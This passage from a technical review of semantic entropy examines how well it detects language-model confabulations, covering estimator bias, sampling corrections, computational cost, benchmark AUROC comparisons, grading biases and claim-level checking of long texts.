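Kuhn and colleagues nevertheless call their formula an unbiased estimator of the entropy. In the blog post on the *Nature* article, Farquhar and colleagues write that the new formula gives much better results, although the two should have the same expected value. The expected values would match if the average ran over samples, because likely meanings would appear more often and so get their proper weight. In a typical set of ten samples, nine would be Paris and contribute 0.11 each, and one would be London and contribute 2.30, for an average of 0.33.

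But the formula in the 2023 paper averages over distinct clusters, so Paris counts once however many samples contain it. In about 65% of batches of ten samples, both cities appear and the score is 1.20. In the other 35%, only Paris appears and the score is 0.11. Even with the exact probability of each cluster, the expected score would be about 0.82, two and a half times the true entropy. The claim of equal expected values is therefore wrong for the published formula.

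Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues found the same flaw in the code, which averaged over clusters as if it had sampled them directly from the model (*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, 2024). They compared it with a weighted version on four OPT models, using ten answers per question. The weighted version raised the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.027 on TriviaQA and CoQA. The difference was far larger on TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that invite common misconceptions and that the model answers in whole sentences. There the 2023 estimator scored between 0.41 and 0.51, no better than guessing, while the weighted version scored between 0.78 and 0.90. The 2023 results therefore probably understated how well the underlying idea works.

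There is a smaller discrepancy between the *Nature* article and the blog post. The article divides the cluster probabilities by their total before computing the entropy. The blog post's formula divides only the weights and leaves the probabilities inside the logarithm unchanged. For the sample above, with Paris at 0.30 and London at 0.10, the article's formula gives 0.56 and the blog's gives 1.48. The difference of 0.92 is −ln 0.40, where 0.40 is the total probability of the sampled wordings. The blog's version therefore gives a higher score when the samples cover less of the model's distribution. Aichberger and colleagues found that this version improved the results of every semantic entropy method they tested, though it no longer measures the entropy of the clusters alone.

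### Meanings that ten samples miss

Even a correct formula can only use the meanings that appear in the sample. If a meaning has a probability of 0.1, the chance that a batch of ten independent samples misses it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If the only other meaning has a probability of 0.9, discrete semantic entropy is 0 for the batches that miss the rare one, although the true value is 0.33. Batches that contain the rare meaning two or three times give scores that are too high, but not by enough to make up for the misses, so the average over all possible batches of ten is 0.27.

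The estimation error is greater when there are many possible meanings. If a model is equally likely to give any of 365 birthdays, the entropy is 5.90, but a score from ten samples can't exceed 2.30. This matters to anyone who sets a fixed cut-off or compares scores from different numbers of samples. It has less effect on how well the scores detect wrong answers, as measured by AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and 2.30 would still be near the top.

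McCabe and colleagues estimate how many meanings it takes for the problem to begin. They assume that meanings follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With more than four meanings, the rarest would appear less than once, on average, in ten samples.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. One solution, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the species seen exactly once. If *f*<sub>1</sub> of *n* samples have a meaning that no other sample shares, the estimated coverage is

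$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If many answers have a meaning that appears only once, further sampling would probably turn up new meanings. In the example with groups of six, three and one, one answer in ten has a meaning no other answer shares, so the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 0.9. McCabe and colleagues divide the number of meanings seen by the coverage to estimate the total number of meanings, which they call the semantic alphabet size. Here it is 3/0.9, or about 3.3. This division is exact only if all meanings are equally likely, because coverage is the total probability of the meanings seen, which can differ from the fraction of meanings seen.

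A formula by the statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen then corrects the entropy:

$$\hat H=-\sum_i\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\,\ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}$$

The estimator first shrinks each observed share $\hat p_i$ to leave room for unseen meanings. It then divides each term by the chance that a meaning with that share would appear in the sample, which gives rare meanings more weight. In the example, the score rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

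The Good–Turing estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because the coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate, based on a graph of how strongly the answers entail one another. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from this graph give a count of meanings that need not be a whole number, since two partly similar answers can count as less than two meanings. Their hybrid estimate is the larger of the two, or the graph-based estimate alone when all the answers differ.

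The weighted score from 100 samples served as a stand-in for the true entropy, which is unknown for a real model. Both the discrete and the weighted scores from ten samples were too low on average. The hybrid had the smallest error of the three discrete estimators in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Its mean squared error was 31% to 64% lower than that of ordinary discrete semantic entropy. On biomedical questions, which can have several correct answers, the error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. But the corrected score was at least ten times too high for three questions where a very rare meaning happened to appear early.

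The more accurate entropy estimate also detected wrong answers better than the uncorrected versions, both weighted and discrete. However, the estimated number of meanings did better still, as did the Kernel Language Entropy of Nikitin and colleagues. Even naive entropy outperformed ordinary semantic entropy in this comparison, contrary to the earlier Oxford results. The models were small, at most 12 billion parameters, but the result suggests that estimating entropy well and predicting errors well are partly separate goals. The researchers also point out that wrong splits in the clustering could offset some of the bias from missed meanings. Correcting only one of these errors might therefore make a system less accurate.

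### Getting more from fewer samples

The method of Ciosek and colleagues takes a Bayesian approach. Instead of computing one entropy from the sample, it maintains a range of possible cluster probabilities, each with a degree of plausibility, and updates them after every answer. In its basic form, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities:

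$$\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha+n_1,\;\dots,\;\alpha+n_K)$$

Here *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of answers with meaning *j*, *K* is the number of possible meanings and α sets how much variety the method assumes before any answers are sampled. The score is the average entropy under this belief. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the score is 0.50 after one answer, 0.46 after two answers that agree and 0.25 after ten that agree. Discrete semantic entropy would be 0 in all three cases, even though ten matching answers are stronger evidence than two.

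Two additions make the method practical:

- **Token probabilities set a minimum.** A meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings put together. If the first answer alone has a probability of 0.95 and there are only two meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.20. This is why the method can give a useful score after a single answer, with nothing to compare it to.
- **The number of meanings has its own belief.** Since *K* is unknown, the method averages over plausible values. It learns how common each value is from 200 training questions, which need no correct answers attached.

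The variance of the belief also measures the remaining uncertainty about the entropy. The method keeps sampling answers until the variance falls below a chosen limit, so easy questions may need one or two answers and hard ones get more. It needed 59% as many samples on average as the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC. The abstract of the journal version of *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* gives this figure as 53%.

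With a fixed number of samples, the Bayesian score has a larger advantage when there are fewer samples. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set, its AUROC was 0.75 with two samples, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.76. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a similar stopping rule with a search for varied answers. They report that their method needs about half as many samples as existing methods when the sample limit is low, and that it improves AUROC by an average of 12.6% with the same number of samples.

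Aichberger and colleagues search for different meanings more directly. Ordinary sampling often produces the same answer again, which adds little information. Their method, SDLG, takes a first answer and looks for a word it can replace with another that would change the meaning but is still likely under the model. It then keeps the text up to the new word and lets the model complete the rest. For example, if the answer to "Who proposed the theory of relativity?" is "Albert Einstein did," SDLG might change "Einstein" to "Schweitzer". An uncertain model might then credit Schweitzer with the theory, while a confident one might write that Schweitzer didn't propose it but Einstein did.

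SDLG searches for unusual answers, so they would count too much without a correction. SDLG corrects for this with importance sampling, which multiplies each answer's weight by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the altered procedure. On CoQA, ten SDLG answers contained 74% more meaning clusters than ten ordinary samples. The method also needed at least 15% to 33% less computation, depending on the question set, because it reuses the beginning of the first answer. With the largest OPT model, AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA but only from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA, and it barely changed on CoQA. The correction relies on a strong assumption about which word the procedure will replace, and the researchers say this assumption needs further study.

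Another option is to have the model assign probabilities to the clusters. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a method called Self-Assessment, which turns the clusters into the options of a multiple-choice question and uses the probability the model gives to each option. These probabilities replace the sample frequencies, but a meaning that never appeared in the sample still can't become an option.

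### What a score costs

The standard method generates ten answers in addition to the one the user sees, though Farquhar and colleagues advise in their blog post that about five are plenty. The software then compares the answers in pairs, with two entailment checks per pair. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so the worst case, in which all ten differ in meaning, takes 90 checks. If all ten agree, 18 checks are enough. The split of six, three and one takes 24 if the groups appear one after another in that order.

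The computation those checks require depends on the judge model. Kuhn and colleagues report that comparing a pair with DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion parameters, took less time than generating a single token with the main model. Each check takes more computation with a general-purpose model such as GPT-3.5. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. They liken this to chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and consider the extra reliability often worth "the extra pennies per query." But Ciosek and colleagues call ten generations per prompt "prohibitively expensive in many practical cases."

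Both judgments can be right, because the extra computation grows with the length of the answers. Generating ten more sentences about a drug takes little computation, but generating ten more answers takes a lot if the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning for each. Probes that predict the score from the model's internal state avoid the extra sampling. An adaptive method may use fewer samples than the standard ten but take longer, because it has to look at each answer before deciding whether to request another. The ten standard samples don't depend on one another, so a provider with enough hardware can generate them all at once.

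## How well the score predicts wrong short answers

The extra computation is worthwhile only if wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. Researchers have mostly tested this on short factual questions, where they can compare each answer with a known correct one. Semantic entropy outperformed other methods in early tests but ranked nearer the middle in later tests on newer models.

### The first tests, on OPT models

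Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and CoQA. The largest model answered 51% of the TriviaQA questions and 82% of the CoQA questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among the ten answers gave 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, where the count differs less between right and wrong answers. The cluster probabilities therefore added more on CoQA.

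Length-normalized naive entropy scored slightly lower than semantic entropy, at 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA. The gap widened with larger models and with more samples, because extra samples often repeat a meaning in different words. A cruder measure, the difference in probability between the two most likely answers, scored only 0.54 on CoQA with the 13-billion-parameter model, partly because those answers may be "Thomas Edison" and "Edison", in which case the difference doesn't reflect doubt about the facts.

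P(True), a method from 2022, uses the model to assess whether a proposed answer is true. In the standard example, the prompt contains the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and a list of "brainstormed ideas", which are answers sampled from the same model (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington). Next come one of these answers, James Monroe, and the question of whether it is true or false. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to "True". The method works poorly unless the prompt also includes several solved examples.

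P(True) did far worse than semantic entropy in 2023, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Its inventors used a proprietary model with 52 billion parameters and 20 solved examples, while the Oxford team used OPT models with at most 30 billion parameters and could fit ten examples in the prompt.

Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its Rouge-L score against the reference answer exceeded 0.3. Rouge-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They checked 200 answers by hand and found that the rule matched their own verdicts 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. Requiring an exact match instead cut the model's measured accuracy on TriviaQA from 51% to 39% but left the AUROC of semantic entropy at 0.83. On CoQA, where correct answers vary more in wording, exact matching lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.675 and nearly eliminated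 its lead over naive entropy, which scored 0.673.

### Thirty combinations in 2024

For the *Nature* article, Farquhar and colleagues replaced OPT with six models tuned to follow instructions: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two and Mistral Instruct. They tested each on TriviaQA and four other sets of questions, which made 30 combinations:

- **SQuAD**: general knowledge, with answers drawn from Wikipedia passages.
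- **BioASQ**: life sciences.
- **NQ-Open**: real queries to Google Search.
- **SVAMP**: elementary-school arithmetic problems in words.

Each dataset supplied 400 test questions. The researchers withheld any supporting passages because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore apply to models answering from memory, which encourages confabulation. An assistant that can look things up may make a different mix of errors.

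The models answered in full sentences of 96 characters on average, so word overlap with a reference of one or two words would have been too low even for correct answers. GPT-4 graded them instead. It received the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and had to reply only "yes" or "no" to whether the two answers meant the same in the context of the question. When a question had several reference answers, matching any of them was enough. The team compared automated grading with human judgments and found that GPT-4 gave the best results.

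The average results over the 30 combinations were:

| Method | Graded examples it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, length-normalized | None | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 400, for training | 0.687 |

Embedding regression uses the model's final hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes before its output. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. It learns the weights from answers already known to be right or wrong. Its performance fell when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. This matters because users rarely ask the kind of questions a detector was trained on.

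Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete variant performed similarly. Semantic entropy outperformed naive entropy by about 0.10, compared with less than 0.03 in 2023. The corrected formula probably explains part of that increase, and full sentences also leave more room for paraphrase than the short answers used in 2023. P(True) improved as the models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive when used with very capable models.

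### Accuracy after refusing the most uncertain questions

Rejection accuracy is the model's accuracy on what remains after the system refuses to answer a given share of questions, starting with the most uncertain. Unlike AUROC, it shows how much a user would gain if the system refused to answer when its score was high.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. From the lowest score to the highest, the answers are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. If the model answers every question, its accuracy is 60%. If it refuses the two questions with the highest scores, six of the remaining eight answers are right, or 75%. If it refuses the six with the highest scores, all four remaining answers are right.

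AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, is the average accuracy over all the cut-offs. Here there are ten possible cut-offs, and the average is 0.84. A random order would average 0.60 and a perfect order 0.89, so the score achieves most of the possible gain. The AUROC for the same order is 0.875, because the wrong answer has the higher score in 21 of the 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

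Unlike AUROC, AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that gets 90% of questions right would have an AURAC of about 0.90 even if the system refused questions at random. AURAC is therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same model, but a higher value for a different model may only mean that the model answers more questions correctly. Semantic entropy had the highest average AURAC in the 2024 experiments, as well as the highest AUROC.

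### Whether most errors are confabulations

Embedding regression could in principle learn to recognize any kind of error, including misconceptions that a model repeats every time. Semantic entropy outperformed it despite detecting only errors that vary between answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues therefore infer that confabulations are "a principal category of errors for actual generations."

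The inference holds only if the regression comes close to the best that a supervised method could do, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. The hidden state of even the smallest LLaMA 2 model has 4,096 numbers, so the regression had to set about ten weights for every training example. It could therefore fit accidental patterns in the 400 examples and miss the general ones. The method that inspired it trained an entire language model to predict its own success, but the Oxford team chose the regression because it was simpler and easier to reproduce. In 2023 they had been unable to run the full version on their hardware. The regression also used only a single hidden state, while semantic entropy used ten additional answers. An AUROC of 0.687 may therefore reflect the weakness of the regression more than a shortage of repeated errors.

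The AUROC of semantic entropy supports the conclusion better on its own. A wrong answer that all ten samples repeat has a score of 0, so it can't score higher than any right answer. At best it ties, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers for which the samples disagreed. Even if every one of those scored higher than every right answer, the result could be no better than

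$$\text{AUROC}\;\le\; f+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1$$

An AUROC of 0.790 implies that, on average, the samples disagreed for at least 58% of the wrong answers in these experiments. The true share must be higher, because real scores don't separate right and wrong answers perfectly.

Disagreement among answers does not prove confabulation. The clustering may have put answers with the same meaning in different clusters, or a systematic error may have produced different wrong answers, as with the letters in DEEPSEEK. The bound also applies only to these models when they answer from memory. But within those limits, it shows without relying on the regression that most errors involved some variation among the answers.

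### Rankings on newer models

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared seven methods on four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. People graded the answers, which makes the ranking of the methods more trustworthy than most. The study took questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA and split the AmbigQA questions into ambiguous and unambiguous sets, giving 12 combinations of model and question set.

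Semantic entropy never ranked first or last for any combination of dataset and model. P(True), stated confidence (the confidence the model reports when asked), and "semantic confidence" (the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the graded one) each ranked first three times. The probability of the answer, with or without length normalization, ranked first in the other three cases. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy ranked fourth with an AUROC of 0.76, while stated confidence reached 0.92. That gap of 0.16 is large, but small differences in rank mean little because each combination had only about 100 answers.

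Semantic confidence is closely related to semantic entropy, but it scores each answer instead of the question, so an answer that most of the other samples contradict gets a lower score. However, it also ranked last in two combinations, so it isn't reliably better.

Naive entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, came last in nine of the 12 combinations, which supports the original reason for grouping. But McCabe and colleagues had found that naive entropy did better than ordinary semantic entropy, so the benefit of grouping seems to depend on the models, the questions and the details of the calculation.

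Seifi and colleagues covered larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, in their study of questions about images. Their results depended on the length of the answers:

| Method | Cost relative to one answer | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
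| P(True) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The short answers were mostly choices from a list of options. Ten samples often gave the same option and formed only 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average, so semantic entropy was at or near 0 for many questions. The entropy of the single most uncertain token did slightly better with less than a fifth of the computation, but it needed a temperature of 1. At the temperature of 0.1 used to produce the answers, its AUROC on short answers fell from 0.75 to 0.62.

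P(True) took less computation here than in the Oxford experiments because the model judged only its own answer, without a list of samples. As Farquhar and colleagues predicted, its average AUROC rose with model size, from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. Kernel Language Entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 at every size. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) scored 0.76 and Kernel Language Entropy 0.72.

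Stated confidence did badly in this study, although it was among the best methods in the tests by Ilia and Aziz. The models gave the maximum confidence in 81% of the usable replies, whether or not the answer was right. A method that depends on what a model writes about itself may work well for one model and fail for another.

Seifi and colleagues got the best results by combining methods. They used token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones, and flagged any question on which the model replied "UNKNOWN" when given that option. This raised the average AUROC to 0.79 but took three times as much compute as generating a plain answer.

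They also measured how many questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. If a model's accuracy is *a* and the permitted error rate is *r*, a perfect detector would let it answer *a*/(1 − *r*) of the questions. Average accuracy on short answers was 62%, so a perfect detector would allow 78%. Semantic entropy allowed 47%, and the best single method allowed 51%. Both fell short because some wrong answers had low uncertainty scores.

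There is little evidence that semantic entropy predicts wrong answers from the smallest models. *HalluScan* tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.473, which the paper reports as 0.527 after reversing the direction of the score. Having the model rate its own claims from 1 to 10 gave an AUROC of 0.688.

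The suggested explanation is that small models repeat popular misconceptions consistently and phrase correct answers in more varied ways. This is plausible for TruthfulQA, one of the three question sets, because it contains many such misconceptions. But the paper used only 50 questions per set and a single run, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 2.5% on one set to 93% on another. An AUROC computed over all three sets together therefore partly measures whether the score is higher on the harder set. When the paper compared the two methods setting by setting, the difference was not statistically significant.

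Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, judges semantic entropy more favorably, based on models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations, the average entropy of individual tokens was practically zero, but repeated sampling revealed disagreement. One Qwen model answered D with a token entropy of 0.000, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A model that gives D a probability above 0.999 would almost never produce four different letters in five samples, so the token figures probably come from a distribution much sharper than the one used for sampling. That would be the same low-temperature problem that Seifi and colleagues found. The comparison therefore doesn't show that token entropy is useless in small models.

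Mudgal measures how much accuracy improves when uncertain questions go to a larger model, but reports no AUROC for semantic entropy. Part of any improvement comes from using the larger model. The Gemma3-1B model consistently gave the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and triggered no useful handovers.

### How grading can change the ranking

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used a program to grade answers, and only 14 of those 61 checked the program's grades against human grades.

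Random grading errors make every method look worse, and they hurt the best methods most. Let α be the share of answers graded right that are really wrong, and β the share graded wrong that are really right. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores, the measured value is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

If both error shares are 10%, a true AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.84, while 0.60 becomes 0.58. The gap between the methods shrinks, but their order stays the same on average.

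The ranking of methods can change if the grading errors and the uncertainty scores have a common cause. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that any such shared bias distorts AUROC systematically, and identify answer length as an important example. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris." The shared word is all of the reference but only a sixth of the reply, so the usual Rouge-L score, which balances the two proportions, is 0.29. A cut-off of 0.3 would mark this correct answer as wrong. A method that treats long answers as uncertain, as raw sequence probability does, would then get credit for flagging it.

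Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, with seven ways of grading the answers. The ranking of the methods changed with the grading. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score when the grading relied on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model graded the answers. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language model graders agreed with them best. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also finds that grading by word overlap makes detectors look better than they are, and that their performance drops steeply when a language model grades the answers. But it recommends answer length as a simple and effective detector, which conflicts with Santilli and colleagues' result under language model grading. Length isn't a dependable sign of error, though it may be informative for models that produce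 long, unfocused answers when they lack the relevant knowledge.

Such distortions can be large enough to change which method ranks first. With Ilia and Aziz's human labels for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, naive entropy, which does not group answers by meaning, was the worst of seven methods, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the least accurate automated graders, its average AUROC rose to 0.96 and it usually ranked first, while semantic confidence, the best method under the human labels, fell to sixth or seventh. One of those graders was exact matching, which accepts only answers worded like the short references. Short answers also tend to have low naive entropy, so length is a likely cause here too.

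Good graders reduce the problem but don't remove it. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, they lowered AUROC by 0.11 on average for stated confidence and by only 0.03 for semantic entropy. This shrank stated confidence's real lead of 0.16 to 0.08. Automated grading can therefore make semantic entropy look closer to the best method than it is.

The 2024 results are less exposed to length bias than the 2023 results because GPT-4 graded the full-sentence answers by meaning. Santilli and colleagues warn of another risk. If the same language model grades the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes can affect the grades and the score in the same direction. The *Nature* experiments used different models for the two tasks, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same company and may share some weaknesses.

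Ilia and Aziz recommend checking an automated grader on the same uncertainty methods it will be used to compare, since graders with similar overall accuracy produced quite different rankings of the methods. In their experiments, about 100 human-graded answers per combination were enough to tell good graders from bad ones.

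## Checking single claims in a longer text

Each short answer in those tests made one statement, so one score was enough. A biography makes many statements, some of which may be false. A reader warned about the whole text wouldn't know which statements to check. The warning would also be unreliable, because two accurate biographies differ in meaning if one includes a detail that the other leaves out. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) applied basic semantic entropy to whole biographies written by five models. The correlation between low entropy and factual accuracy was only 0.31 to 0.47. Checking each claim separately and averaging the scores raised it to between 0.56 and 0.73.

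Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions to keep the subject fixed. They rejected another option, which was to keep the text up to a certain point, regenerate the next sentence several times and compute the entropy of the new versions. The next sentence might describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in another, and both could be true. The variation would then come from the choice of topic rather than from uncertainty about the facts.

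### From claims to questions

The procedure in the *Nature* article has five steps:

1. **Split the text.** A language model lists the factual claims, each as a separate sentence.
2. **Write questions.** For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer. The prompt includes the text so far, rules out yes-or-no questions and forbids using specific facts from the claim.
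3. **Answer them again.** The model that wrote the text gives three new answers to each question, in as few words as possible.
4. **Compute the entropy.** The original claim joins the three answers, and the software computes the discrete semantic entropy of all four.
5. **Average.** The claim's score is the mean over its six questions.

The six questions come from running the same prompt twice, with three questions each time, because the questions from a single run sometimes missed obvious aspects of the claim.

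The researchers used DeBERTa to test entailment here because it gave a higher AUROC on the training data than the alternatives. But it misses slightly more real matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they relaxed the rule to accept one-way entailment without contradiction. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same cluster, avoiding the false warning about BSkyB. However, it can also merge a vague answer with a specific one, so "Switzerland" would count as agreeing with "Zurich" even when the model can identify only the country.

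GPT-4 often refused to answer, and three replies of "unknown" would form a single cluster and look like agreement. Another rule therefore assigns a question the maximum uncertainty if more than half of its answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". For four answers, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose a model writes a biography of an invented engineer, Clara Weiss, that includes the claim "Clara Weiss studied engineering in Zurich." The six questions might produce these results:

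| Question | New answers | Cluster sizes, including the claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did she study? | Zurich, Lausanne, Munich | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| In which city did she live as a student? | Zurich, Zurich, Munich | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| Which university did she attend? | ETH Zurich, ETH Zurich, TU Munich | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| What subject did she study? | Engineering, three times | 4 | 0 |
| What was her field of training? | Engineering, three times | 4 | 0 |
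| When did she begin her studies? | Unknown, three times | Refusal rule | 1.39 |
| Average | | | 0.59 |

The relaxed rule lowers the entropy for the third question. "ETH Zurich" is more specific than the claim, so strict equivalence would have left the claim in its own cluster and raised the entropy to 1.04.

The model's uncertainty is about the city, and the three questions about it average 0.72. The two questions about her subject lower the score, and the question about dates raises it even though the claim doesn't mention a date. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are not always well targeted and that the difficulty of this step is the main source of errors in the procedure.

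Including the original claim makes the score depend on what the text says. If all three new answers were "Munich", their entropy alone would be 0, but adding the claim would raise it to 0.56. That is still low for a claim that every new answer contradicts. The score would be the same if two answers supported the claim and one didn't, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on which one contains the claim.

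### The FactualBio test

To test the procedure, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage online. The resulting dataset, FactualBio, contains 150 claims. The researchers labeled the claims by hand and found 45 of them false.

The researchers compared semantic entropy with two other methods. In the first, a simple self-check, they showed GPT-4 the claim and the text before it and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The second was P(True), with the new answers to each question as the brainstormed ideas. Because they didn't have GPT-4's token probabilities, they ran the P(True) prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies instead.

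Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both other methods. It also gave the highest accuracy on the remaining claims until the system had refused the most uncertain 20%, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate. The team couldn't test embedding regression, naive entropy or the standard form of semantic entropy, because all three need access to the model's probabilities or hidden states.

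The test is small, with only 45 false and 105 true claims. Even if the claims were independent, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 by a standard approximation. Claims in the same biography probably aren't independent, since a biography that mixes up two people will get several facts wrong. The test also covers only one model and one type of text.

The procedure takes many more model calls than a check on a short answer. A biography with seven claims, about the average in FactualBio, takes one call to split the text, 14 to write the questions and 126 to answer them. The answers are only a few words long, but each prompt includes the text so far.

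### Comparing claims with resampled texts

Many later methods work without the questions. They have the model write the whole text again several times and check how many of the new versions support each claim. The facts can appear in any order, but a true detail that most versions leave out will look doubtful.

Bouchard and colleagues compared this approach with question-based semantic entropy on biographies and on texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They also tested a graph method, which pools the claims from all the versions, links each claim to the versions that support it and measures how central the claim is. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models, with the calls worked out for a text of 25 claims, which was typical:

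| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checked against ten new versions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Graph method (closeness centrality) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 31 |
| Semantic entropy of answers to questions | 0.61 | 0.55 | 176 |

The methods differ less in computation than in number of calls, because a call for a new biography produces much more text than a call for a short answer. However, the simplest method needs only about five new versions, since adding more raised its AUROC by less than 0.01. Semantic entropy did worse even than asking the model how confident it was in each claim, which scored 0.64 on biographies and 0.62 on the other texts.

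The researchers attribute much of the poor result to the small size of the claims. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is hard to turn into a good question. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so varied answers don't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The full sentence, which lists all five professions, allows a question with a single correct answer. When the researchers used whole sentences with two questions each, semantic entropy averaged 0.66 on biographies, close to the 0.69 for checking sentences against new versions. But a score for a whole sentence doesn't show which part is wrong.

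Their version also differs from the one in *Nature*. It uses one question per claim instead of six, splits the text more finely and leaves the original claim out of the answers. If a biography gives a wrong year but the model gives the right one whenever asked, the entropy is 0 and this version misses the error. So the comparison is strong evidence against using one question for each small claim, but weaker evidence against the original procedure.

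In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) report much better results for semantic entropy. They tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash on two sets of real people and things from Wikipedia, with 7,407 claims in all. Discrete semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for P(True) and 0.61 to 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares a text with resampled ones. This reverses the ranking that Bouchard and colleagues found. Neither study isolates the cause, since the models and the details of the methods differ, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge entailment while Bouchard and colleagues used DeBERTa.

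Zhao and colleagues' own method, SeSE, did better still, scoring 0.81 to 0.86 and beating semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.06. It links each claim to the new versions that support it, then arranges claims and versions into nested groups so that a random walk along the links has the shortest possible description. A claim's score is the amount of information needed to locate it in that arrangement. Widely supported claims lie in a dense core and get low scores. With ten new versions and 25 claims, a language model has to make 250 entailment checks, though these can run in parallel.

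### Mistakes that carry over

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) tries to fix a weakness in comparing claims with resampled texts. A model may give a person the wrong profession early in a biography, then invent a career to match. If it does this in most versions, the invented details will support one another, even though the model may give inconsistent answers when asked about the profession separately. The *Nature* procedure also has this problem, because the prompt for each new answer includes the text so far. An early error can influence the answers meant to test a later claim.

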